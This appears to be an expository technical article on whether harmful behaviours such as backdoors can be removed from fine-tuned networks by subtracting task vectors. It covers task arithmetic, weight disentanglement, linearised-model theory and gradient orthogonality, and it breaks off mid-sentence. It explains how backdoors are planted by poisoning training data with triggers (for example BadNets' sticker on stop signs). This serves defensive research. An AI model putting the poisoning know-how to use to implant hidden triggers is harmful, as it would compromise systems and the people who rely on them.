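# Are harmful and benign behaviours separable in the weights of fine-tuned networks?

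## Task vectors, backdoors and three meanings of "separable"

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. Pre-training fits them to a broad body of data, such as web text or captioned images. Fine-tuning then continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as photographs of traffic signs. Anyone with both sets of weights can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by subtracting the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones. The result is a vector, a long list of numbers that a developer can add to a network or subtract from it.

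Some defences against harmful behaviour assume that the behaviour has a vector of its own. A developer who discovers the behaviour after training could then subtract that vector and keep the network's useful abilities, without retraining. If the assumption is wrong, subtraction damages those abilities too, and the developer has to retrain or find another remedy.

### Task vectors and task arithmetic

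Let $\theta_0$ stand for all the weights of a pre-trained network and $\theta_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$. The task vector is the difference:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

The term comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who also proposed calculating with such vectors. To edit a network with weights $\theta$, they add a scaled task vector:

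$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau_t$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds the task and a negative $\lambda$ negates it. Adding several vectors, $\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t$, should give one network that handles several tasks. The operations work weight by weight, so the networks must share an architecture, and in these experiments they also shared a pre-trained starting point. If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the task vector is 0.03. Subtracting the whole vector from the fine-tuned network returns the weight to 0.50, while subtracting it from the pre-trained network moves the weight to 0.47, a value that no training run produced.

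That extrapolation has surprisingly little effect outside the targeted task. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, with eight image-classification tasks to forget and ImageNet, a general image benchmark, as the control. In the largest CLIP model they used, negation cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while control accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same magnitude in each layer reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%, so the drop depended mainly on the direction of the change rather than its size.

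Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Many language-model experiments use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix $W_0$ with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, the correction is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$, the rank, is small. The saving is easy to work out from the parameter count in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights, whereas a rank-8 correction to it has $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ trainable numbers, 256 times fewer. For the language model GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the original *LoRA* (2021) paper put the reduction at up to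 10,000 times.

Multiplying out $BA$ for each matrix gives an ordinary task vector, so the same arithmetic applies. However, the low rank limits the change in each matrix to at most $r$ independent directions, and all combinations of those directions form a subspace. Researchers comparing two LoRA updates therefore often measure how much their subspaces overlap, as well as the angle between the updates.

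### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *BadNets* (2017) describes a well-known example, a traffic-sign detector trained to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small mark, such as a yellow square, appeared on them. The detector labelled more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

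Attackers commonly plant such a behaviour by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the examples and change the labels of those examples to the output they want. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor because their images lack the trigger, so describing a backdoored classifier takes two measures. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A working backdoor has high CA and high ASR, and a successful repair brings ASR close to zero without changing CA. Low ASR alone does not show that a repair succeeded, since a ruined network that outputs "yield" for every picture also has an ASR of zero.

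Backdoors are usually removed by full retraining or by fine-tuning on clean data. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as prohibitively expensive for large models and notes that fine-tuning frequently erases pre-trained knowledge. It proposes subtracting the backdoor from the weights instead. This requires the backdoor to be separable from the rest of what the network learned, and "separable" can mean at least three things.

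### The geometric claim

In the geometric sense, two behaviours are separable if their vectors or subspaces are orthogonal, or overlap little. The usual measure for two vectors is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{\tau_1\cdot\tau_2}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\,\lVert\tau_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It can be calculated from the weights alone, without running the network.

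Ilharco and colleagues found that the CLIP task vectors were "typically close to orthogonal". The exceptions were related tasks, such as two datasets of digits and a set of traffic signs, many of which carry numbers. They speculated that orthogonality lets the vectors combine with little interference, but they did not test this. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0001 for a network with 100 million weights. One would expect near-orthogonality from unrelated vectors, but also from many that interact, so a small cosine is weak evidence that two vectors don't interact.

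Geometric measures of interference can disagree. *Model Merging* (2026) includes a score called singular task interference, which is zero when the tasks' subspaces are orthogonal and grows as they share directions. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the variance between task vectors at each weight as a proxy for interference. Two identical task vectors have zero variance, and so no interference by this proxy, but their singular task interference is well above zero because they share every direction. The measures disagree because variance measures conflict between two changes, while singular task interference measures whether they use the same part of weight space.

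### The functional claim

The functional claim concerns outputs. It holds when each task vector changes what the network does on its own inputs and nowhere else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave this property the name weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $D_t$ be the domain of task $t$, the set of inputs to which the task applies. The domains must not intersect. Weight disentanglement then requires

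$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\[2pt] f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the domains}\end{cases}$$

for the coefficients $\alpha_t$ in use. In words: on an input from task $t$, a network with all the vectors behaves exactly like a network with only vector $t$, and on an input from no task it behaves like the pre-trained network. The formal definition in the paper writes the output as a sum, $\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x)$, in which each $g_t$ is zero outside $D_t$ and $g_0$ is zero inside all the domains. The two forms are equivalent. Neither requires the output to change linearly with the weights.

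Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, so the same paper defines a disentanglement error. For two tasks it is

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\;f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of inputs for task $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. For classifiers, "dist" is 1 if the two networks predict different classes and 0 if they agree. Each task contributes the share of its inputs on which adding the second vector changes the prediction, so the total ranges from 0 to 2.

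To illustrate the calculation, suppose we have ten photographs of road signs, each in a clean version and a version with a sticker that triggers the backdoor. One task vector encodes ordinary sign recognition, and the other encodes the backdoor, which is meant to make the model classify signs with the sticker as "speed limit". Both vectors have a coefficient of 1.

| Sign | Clean image, clean vector only | Clean image, both vectors | Triggered image, backdoor's vector only | Triggered image, both vectors |
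|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| 2 | stop | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| 3 | yield | yield | speed limit | speed limit |
| 4 | stop | stop | speed limit | stop |
| 5 | yield | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| 6 | no entry | no entry | speed limit | speed limit |
| 7 | stop | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| 8 | no entry | no entry | speed limit | no entry |
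| 9 | yield | yield | speed limit | speed limit |
| 10 | stop | stop | stop | stop |

On clean images the predictions differ once, at sign 5. On triggered images they differ twice, at signs 4 and 8. So

$$\xi(1,1)=\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{2}{10}=0.3$$

This calculation doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose that sign 3 is a no-entry sign, sign 5 is a stop sign, and the other clean predictions are right. Adding the backdoor's vector then raises clean accuracy from 80% to 90% because it corrects the prediction for sign 5, but $\xi$ still counts that change as an error. The mistake at sign 3 doesn't add to $\xi$, since both networks make it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that disentanglement is separate from performance, and Favero (2025) repeats the point in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. A pair of task vectors that changed no predictions would have a perfect score of zero. The error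 also leaves part of the definition untested, because it is measured only on the two tasks' own inputs and not on inputs outside both.

### The interventional claim

The claim that matters most to a defender is interventional: subtracting one vector removes one behaviour and spares the other. For a backdoored network with weights $\theta_b$ and an estimate $\hat\tau$ of the harmful vector, the edit is

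$$\theta_{\text{clean}}=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau$$

and the test consists of measuring ASR and CA before and after.

If weight disentanglement holds, subtracting a good estimate of the triggered task's vector should remove the attack. Suppose that $\theta_b=\theta_0+\tau_c+\tau_t$, where $\tau_c$ is the vector for the clean task and $\tau_t$ the vector for the triggered one, and that we subtract $\tau_t$ exactly. On a clean image, the output is $f(x;\theta_0+\tau_c)$ both before and after, so CA doesn't change. On a triggered image, the output changes from $f(x;\theta_0+\tau_t)$, which the attacker chose, to $f(x;\theta_0)$, the pre-trained network's answer. A stop sign with a sticker may therefore still not get the fine-tuned network's correct answer.

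The converse inference is weaker. Subtraction moves the weights along a single line, and the defender normally uses validation data to pick the best $\alpha$ on that line. It can succeed at that $\alpha$ even if the two vectors interact strongly at other coefficients. It can also fail because $\hat\tau$ is a poor estimate of the harmful vector, even if the behaviours are separable.

### Where the claims come apart

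Orthogonal task vectors can interfere. For example, suppose a toy network has two weights and output $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, starting from $w_1=w_2=1$. One task vector adds 1 to $w_1$ and another adds 1 to $w_2$, so they are orthogonal. Either vector alone doubles the output to $2x$, but together they give $4x$, so the second vector changes the effect of the first on every non-zero input. Conversely, two task vectors can have a cosine close to 1 without interfering in the network's behaviour, if both make a large change to a weight that never affects the output.

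The same caution applies to larger networks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, treat orthogonality as a sign of disentanglement and explicitly not as its direct cause. In their theory, both follow when different tasks rely on different internal features. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, found that simple summaries of the weights did not predict how strongly unseen pairs of language-model task vectors would interact. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, found that angles between low-rank updates predicted little about how well the updates combined. Their result deserves less weight because the combined models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the test questions correctly, so there was hardly any performance to predict.

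Even so, researchers often infer one claim from another. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026), a model's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 61.3% to about 50% after the researchers added two mathematical task vectors at full strength. They concluded that the vectors occupy partly overlapping subspaces. The fall is good evidence of functional damage, but orthogonal vectors could also have caused it. Abdelraheem and colleagues make the reverse inference, taking a low disentanglement error between clean and triggered tasks as evidence that the vectors "correspond to distinct directions". But the error compares predictions, and a low value is compatible with many angles between the vectors.

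### Why the domain matters

A backdoor looks like a favourable case for the functional claim. The trigger divides the inputs into images with the sticker and images without it, and Abdelraheem and colleagues use these groups as the two domains in the disentanglement equation. The attacker also wants the network's answers on clean images to stay the same, because changes there would reveal the attack. The poisoned training set therefore trains the network to change its answer only when the trigger is present.

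Disentanglement is defined only for distinct domains, but having distinct domains does not guarantee it. A stop sign with a sticker is still mostly a picture of a stop sign, so the network may process signs with and without the sticker using many of the same features. Liu and colleagues identify shared features as the case where their guarantee fails.

General harmfulness may not meet the entry condition, because harmful and benign behaviour can be two possible answers to the same input. A language model can give a toxic reply to a harmless question or bad medical advice to a sincere one, and the same request for security code may come from an administrator or a thief. A researcher can stipulate a domain, such as "requests for dangerous information", but if a vector comes from harmful fine-tuning, its effects need not stay within that domain. Safety training, the opposite of harmful fine-tuning,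 provides indirect evidence for this worry. Zhu and colleagues found that a safety vector interacted with a coding vector more than a mathematics vector did, and that the difference appeared on ordinary code and instruction prompts.

The lack of a distinct input domain undermines the functional claim as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define it, but the interventional claim could still hold. Toxic text can follow almost any prompt, yet Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic output from the language model GPT-2 by subtracting a task vector.

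## Theory: when weight changes for different tasks do not interfere

Weight disentanglement describes how a network behaves, but not why. To explain it, researchers usually start from a simplified network whose output changes linearly with its weights. In such a network, the condition for two tasks not to interfere is a single equation.

### The linearised model

Take a network with pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ and add a change $\tau$. If the change is small, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new output:

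$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau)=f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output on image $x$ changes with that weight. A network that follows this formula even for large weight changes is a linearised model. Its output is linear in the weights but is still a complicated function of the image.

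With two task vectors, the formula becomes

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0)+\alpha_1\tau_1^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)+\alpha_2\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The two effects simply add up. That alone does not make the model disentangled, because the second vector may still have an effect on the first task's inputs. For disentanglement, the last term has to vanish there:

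$$\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every } x\in D_1$$

and the same must hold with the tasks swapped. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a linearised model, this condition is equivalent to disentanglement on the tasks' own inputs. It does involve a right angle, but between one task's vector and the gradients on the other task's inputs, not between the two task vectors.

Before 2023, a common explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like its linearised version. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to linearised CLIP models. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell in every model, so fine-tuning had relied on the non-linear part of the network. Adding eight task vectors to the CLIP model ViT-B/32 gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the ordinary network and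 57.1% in the linearised one, so linearity doesn't explain why task arithmetic works in CLIP.

Linearity in the weights does not guarantee success either. The same researchers linearised a randomly initialised ViT-B/32 and fine-tuned it on each task. Average single-task accuracy reached 27.8%, but adding the eight task vectors together reduced it to 3.8%, below the untrained network's 5.3%. Because this model is linear in its weights by construction, the most likely cause is that the vectors changed its outputs on inputs from other tasks.

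### A backdoor with two weights

A model with two weights illustrates what the condition requires. Let $f(x;\theta)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, with both weights initially zero. The first input coordinate stands for the ordinary content of an image, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present. A clean input is $(1,0)$ and a triggered one is $(1,1)$. A positive output means the correct class, and a negative output means the attacker's class. Because the model is linear, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ on each input equals that input.

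Suppose clean training gives the weights $(1,0)$ and poisoned training gives $(1,-2)$. The poisoned model outputs 1 on the clean input and $-1$ on the triggered one, so the backdoor works. The clean task's vector is $(1,0)$ and the backdoor's vector is the remainder, $(0,-2)$. Subtracting the backdoor's vector from the poisoned weights removes the backdoor exactly. The weights return to $(1,0)$, the clean output stays at 1, and the triggered output rises from $-1$ to 1.

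Yet the two vectors are not disentangled. The output on triggered inputs is $-2$ with the backdoor's vector alone and $-1$ with both, because the clean vector adds 1 on those inputs too. The disentanglement error from the previous section counts only changes in the predicted class, and both outputs are negative, so $\xi(1,1)=0$. If we scale the clean vector by 3, the triggered output becomes $3-2=1$, which flips the prediction, so $\xi(3,1)=1$. An error of zero at one pair of coefficients therefore does not rule out an interaction that changes predictions at another pair.

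Removal succeeded here because it requires only half of the condition, that the backdoor's vector does not act on clean inputs. After the subtraction, the triggered input gets the correct class only because the clean vector acts on it. If the model also met the other half of the condition, the clean vector would not act on triggered inputs, and their output would return to the starting value of 0, which is not an answer. Because removal needs only the first half, the coefficient does not have to be exact. A defender who subtracts 1.5 times the backdoor's vector still gets a clean output of 1, and a triggered output of 2.

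Whether a vector meets the one-sided condition depends on the data that produced it. If we start from zero and train only on the triggered input, with a target of $-2$, gradient descent moves along the gradient $(1,1)$ and ends at $(-1,-1)$. This vector changes the triggered output by the same amount as $(0,-2)$, but it also lowers the clean output by 1. The poisoned training set avoided this side effect because its clean examples kept the clean output from changing.

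### Why cosine similarity can mislead

The same two inputs show that the angle between task vectors is a poor guide to interference, even in a linear model.

| First vector (clean task) | Second vector (triggered task) | Cosine | Effect of first vector on triggered input | Effect of second vector on clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,-2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | −0.71 | 1 | −1 |
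| $(1,-1)$ | $(0,1)$ | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Only the pair in the bottom row is disentangled, and its vectors are 135 degrees apart. The pair above it has the same cosine but interferes in both directions. The orthogonal pair in the top row interferes in one direction.

The linear condition can also mislead in a non-linear model. Suppose the product network from the previous section, $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$, starts with both weights at zero and has task vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The gradient at the starting point is $(\theta_2x,\theta_1x)=(0,0)$, so neither vector has any effect in the linearised model, and the pair satisfies the linear condition. In the real model, each vector alone leaves the output at zero, but adding both with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ gives $\alpha_1\alpha_2x$, which is $0.01x$ when both coefficients are 0.1 and $9x$ when both are 3.

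The second-order Taylor expansion of a larger network has a term of the same form, $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\tau_1^\top H(x)\,\tau_2$, where $H(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. So two task vectors can satisfy the linear condition and still interfere once the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are large enough.

### The neural tangent kernel and localised eigenfunctions

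For a network with millions of weights, it helps to restate the linear condition in terms of inputs. The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients on two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

A training step on $x$ also changes the output on $x'$ if the kernel between them is large, but not if it is zero. In the two-weight model, the kernel between the clean and the triggered input is 1, so training on the triggered input alone changed the output on the clean input.

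Gradient descent on a linearised model builds the task vector out of the gradients on the training inputs $x_\nu$. The effect of that vector on any other input is then a weighted sum of kernel values:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)-f(x;\theta_0)=\sum_\nu\beta_\nu\,k(x_\nu,x)$$

where training determines the weights $\beta_\nu$. Two tasks don't interfere if each task's sum is zero on the other task's inputs.

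Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues identify a structure that makes these sums vanish. A kernel decomposes into eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that combine to form every function the linearised model can learn. An eigenfunction is localised if it is zero outside the domain of one task. Suppose the function for traffic signs uses only eigenfunctions that are zero on photographs of cars, and the function for cars uses only eigenfunctions that are zero on traffic signs. Adding the two functions then leaves each unchanged on its own task's inputs, so localisation is sufficient for task arithmetic in a linearised model.

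Localisation isn't always necessary, as the two-weight model shows. Its eigenfunctions are approximately $(0.53, 0.85)$ and $(0.85, -0.53)$, where the first entry is the value on the clean input and the second is the value on the triggered input. Both eigenfunctions are non-zero on both inputs, so neither is localised. But 0.53 times the first plus 0.85 times the second gives $(1,0)$, because the two contributions cancel on the triggered input. This is the function given by the vector $(1,-1)$ in the bottom row of the table.

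Such cancellation is possible only if the eigenfunctions are linearly dependent on the domain where they cancel. If the non-zero eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each domain separately, localisation is necessary as well as sufficient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give an example with data spread evenly around a ring. For a fully connected network at random initialisation, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves that extend around the whole ring and are linearly independent on any stretch of it. Task arithmetic is therefore impossible in that setting.

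To test whether CLIP has localised eigenfunctions, they computed the kernel on random subsets of 200 images per dataset. When the task was classifying aerial scenes and the control was photographs of cars, the eigenfunctions had much more of their total squared value on the aerial scenes. This supports the explanation, but aerial scenes and cars are easy to tell apart. The result doesn't show that CLIP has eigenfunctions that separate a clean photograph from the same photograph with a small sticker, which are much more alike.

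### The role of pre-training

In a randomly initialised network, the eigenfunctions were much less localised, and task arithmetic also failed with ordinary fine-tuning. A ViT-B/32 trained from scratch averaged 48.5% accuracy on the individual tasks. Adding all eight task vectors together gave an average accuracy of 5.5%, almost the same as before training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that networks acquire weight disentanglement during pre-training.

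The kind of pre-training may matter too. CLIP learns from a broad collection of captioned images. The same team repeated the addition experiment with a ViT-B/16 that had learned only to sort images from the ImageNet benchmark into 1,000 classes. Average accuracy after addition was 54.9%, against 75.5% for the CLIP model of the same architecture. This comparison is less controlled than the one with random weights, because the ImageNet model also needed a new output layer for each task.

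Researchers still don't know how pre-training produces disentanglement. Favero, who helped introduce the concept, said so in 2025 and asked which aspects of the training objective and of large, diverse data were responsible. Without an answer, researchers can't predict from a network's training history how well its tasks will separate, so they have to measure it.

### Error maps and the cost of linearity

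The most direct measurements are maps of the disentanglement error. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took pairs of benign tasks, varied both coefficients from −3 to 3, and estimated the error at 400 grid points, using 2,048 test images per dataset. In the ordinary ViT-B/32, the error was very low in a small region around the pre-trained weights and increased when both coefficients exceeded 1. The low-error region was larger in larger models, perhaps because each weight has to change less to fit a new task. The language model T5 also had such a region for the pair of sentiment analysis and question answering.

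The maps cover two vectors at a time, and large coefficients have a greater effect with eight. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, added eight ordinary task vectors to ViT-B/32. With every coefficient at 1, average accuracy was 32.0%, below the pre-trained model's 48.4%. With the best common coefficient, it was 73.5%. The vectors were the same in both cases, so whether the tasks appeared compatible depended entirely on the coefficient.

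Linearised models have much larger low-error regions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared ordinary networks with two kinds of linearised network. One used task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning, and the other used vectors from fine-tuning the linearised model directly. The table gives average accuracy over eight tasks. "Share kept" is accuracy after addition as a percentage of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on one task. For negation, lower accuracy is better, and every model kept at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy.

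| Network | ViT-B/32: addition | Share kept | Negation | ViT-L/14: addition | Share kept | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| Linearised, ordinary vectors | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| Linearised, own vectors | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

Reusing the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning in a linearised model reduced interference but also reduced accuracy, because the linearised model was worse at each task on its own. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly recovered most of that loss. Ordinary fine-tuning still gave the highest accuracy on single tasks, though its advantage shrank as models grew.

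In some models the trade-off is unfavourable. The linearised ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 again kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy than the ordinary version, but its accuracy after addition was lower, at 41.8% compared with 54.9%. Linearised models also take two to three times as long to run. A defender who receives a backdoored model usually gets one that someone else fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so the top row of the table is the relevant one.

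### Feature overlap

The linear condition specifies what non-interference requires, but doesn't explain how a network could meet it. Liu and colleagues propose that a network meets it when different tasks use different internal features. Each layer computes many features, each of which depends on one column of the layer's weight matrix. Let $I_t$ be the set of features that affect the output on inputs from task $t$. They prove that if $I_1$ and $I_2$ have no features in common, the two tasks are disentangled in the linearised model.

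The proof splits the interference of task 2 on an input $x$ from task 1 into a sum over columns:

$$\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=\sum_k\big\langle(\tau_2)_k,\;\nabla_{w_k}f(x;\theta_0)\big\rangle$$

Here $w_k$ is a column of weights and $(\tau_2)_k$ is the change that task 2 makes to it. If task 2 doesn't use feature $k$, training on task 2 leaves the column unchanged and the first factor is zero. If task 2 uses feature $k$, then task 1 doesn't, so the output on $x$ doesn't depend on the column and the second factor is zero. So every term in the sum is zero.

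When both tasks use a feature, both factors are generally non-zero and the guarantee no longer applies, though the terms might still cancel, as the eigenfunctions did in the two-weight model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect separation is rare in practice because distinct tasks often share underlying features.

Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_l\big\lVert(\Delta W^{(l)})^\top\Delta W^{(l)}-I\big\rVert_F^2$$

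where $\Delta W^{(l)}$ is the change to the weight matrix of layer $l$. The penalty pushes the columns of each change towards unit length and right angles to one another. It applies within a single task's update and makes no reference to any other task. The claim that it also separates different tasks rests on two further assumptions. One is that the gradients on a task's inputs all point in roughly the same direction as its task vector. The other is that the updates for two tasks behave like independent random draws from the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. That second assumption seems least plausible for tasks that share features, since both would have reason to change the same columns in related ways, and this is the case that the penalty is meant to handle.

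The method did help in experiments. When eight ordinary task vectors were added on ViT-L/14, it raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. In negation on ViT-B/32, it lowered accuracy on the target tasks from 25.1% to 18.6% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. In linearised models, negation improved by less than two percentage points, and it did not improve at all on ViT-L/14.

The largest reported gains are in the share of single-task accuracy that remains after the weight changes for different tasks are added together. On ViT-B/32, this share rose from 77.6% to 93.9%, and accuracy after addition rose from 70.3% to 73.4%. Dividing accuracy after addition by the share kept gives a rough estimate of single-task accuracy, and this estimate fell from about 91% to about 78%. Much of the increase in the share kept therefore reflects weaker single-task models.

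### A penalty on the interference itself

Porrello and colleagues penalise the quantity in the linear condition directly. In a linearised model, adding the vector $\tau_2$ changes the output on an input $x$ by $\alpha_2J(x)\tau_2$, where $J(x)$ contains the gradients of all the outputs. The average squared change over task 1's inputs is

$$\alpha_2^2\,\tau_2^\top G_1\tau_2,\qquad G_1=\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_1}J(x)^\top J(x)$$

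This is zero exactly when $\tau_2$ has no effect on any of those inputs. In the two-weight backdoor, the penalty for acting on the clean input is 0 for $(0,-2)$ and 1 for $(-1,-1)$, so it correctly identifies $(0,-2)$ as the vector a defender can subtract safely. Cosine similarity with the clean vector also happens to rank these two correctly, but it would penalize the harmless pair in the bottom row of the table too.

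$G_1$ is too large to use directly. For a network with 100 million weights, it has $10^{16}$ entries. Porrello and colleagues therefore approximate it with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's block of $G_1$ with the product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. They then merge the matrices for all the other tasks into one pair per layer, so the resources needed for training don't grow with the number of tasks.

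The paper calls the method "dataless" because training on one task doesn't require the other tasks' data. The small matrices must still be computed from that data beforehand, but 128 examples per task were enough, and computing them for all eight tasks took about four minutes.

On ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the accuracy of linearised models after addition from 78.8% to 86.0%. It also made accuracy nearly insensitive to the coefficients, which could all be set to 1 with accuracy still at 85.8%. A rival method that does train on the other tasks' data reached 85.6%. On six language tasks with T5, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, but the rival method reached 81.3%. The researchers suggest that text may need a more accurate approximation of $G$.

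The results for negation are stronger still. Accuracy on the target tasks fell to 3.4% on ViT-B/32, compared with 9.3% for a linearised model without the penalty and 20.4% for an ordinary one, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random guessing would give about 4.7% on these eight tasks, so the edited model has not simply lost the ability to recognise the images. Its outputs must to some extent be biased against the correct answers, which shows that subtracting a vector from the pre-trained weights can reverse a behaviour as well as erase it.

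Only someone who controls the fine-tuning can use either training method. Developers can use them to make benign tasks more separable, but an attacker has no reason to do the same for a backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute $G$ for triggered inputs.

### Where the theory predicts failure

The main risk for separating backdoors is that triggered and clean images share features, since a triggered image is mostly the same as a clean one. The backdoor can still be separable if training stores it in weights that matter only when the trigger is present, like the second weight in the two-weight model. The backdoor's vector should then be nearly orthogonal to the gradients on clean inputs, which researchers can check in a trained classifier.

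Large coefficients can cause interference even when the linear condition holds at the starting weights, because the interaction between two vectors grows with the product of their coefficients. A defender may run into this problem by scaling up a poor estimate of the backdoor's vector until the attack stops working. Merging many models at full strength carries the same risk.

The main reason to expect disentanglement doesn't apply when pre-training is weak, so results from a large CLIP model may not carry over to a small classifier trained from scratch, or vice versa. The experiments with random weights mean that separability has to be tested separately in each kind of network. They don't rule out a separable backdoor in a small classifier, since they used eight unrelated tasks rather than a trigger.

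Overlapping domains are a different kind of problem. The definition of disentanglement excludes them, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an input $x$ belongs to both tasks. Disentanglement then requires the output with both vectors to equal the output with either one alone:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1)=f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_2\tau_2)$$

Setting $\alpha_2=0$ gives $f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1)=f(x;\theta_0)$, so the first vector has no effect on $x$, and by the same argument neither does the second. Two vectors that both affect a shared input therefore cannot be disentangled. Subtracting a vector for general harmfulness from a language model would be useful only if it changed the dangerous part of an answer and preserved the rest. The theory cannot express that requirement, because it only distinguishes inputs that a vector affects from inputs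 that it does not.

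## Gradient measurements in backdoored image classifiers

If a network stores a backdoor in weights that clean images barely use, then clean and triggered training images should push its weights in different directions. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured those directions for a wide range of attacks and compared the results with how well existing defences worked.

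In an earlier paper, *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated the clean task and the backdoor task as probability distributions over images and labels. They measured the distance between the distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that backdoors further from the clean task were easier to detect. But this distance depends only on the data, so it gives no information about where a network stores the backdoor.

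### The orthogonality score

To compute the orthogonality score, Zhang and colleagues pass a random batch of 1,024 clean images and a random batch of 1,024 triggered images through the network. For each batch, they average the gradient of the training loss over the images, which gives a vector with one entry per weight. The score is the angle between the two vectors.

The study counts an angle of roughly 70° as orthogonal, a convention from earlier research on forgetting in neural networks. This is generous, because a 70° angle has a cosine of 0.34, while two random directions in a network with 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, have a typical cosine of 0.0003.

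The theory behind the score treats poisoned training as two tasks in sequence. The network first learns the backdoor, reaching weights $\theta_1$, and then the clean task, reaching $\theta_2$. The orthogonality assumption is

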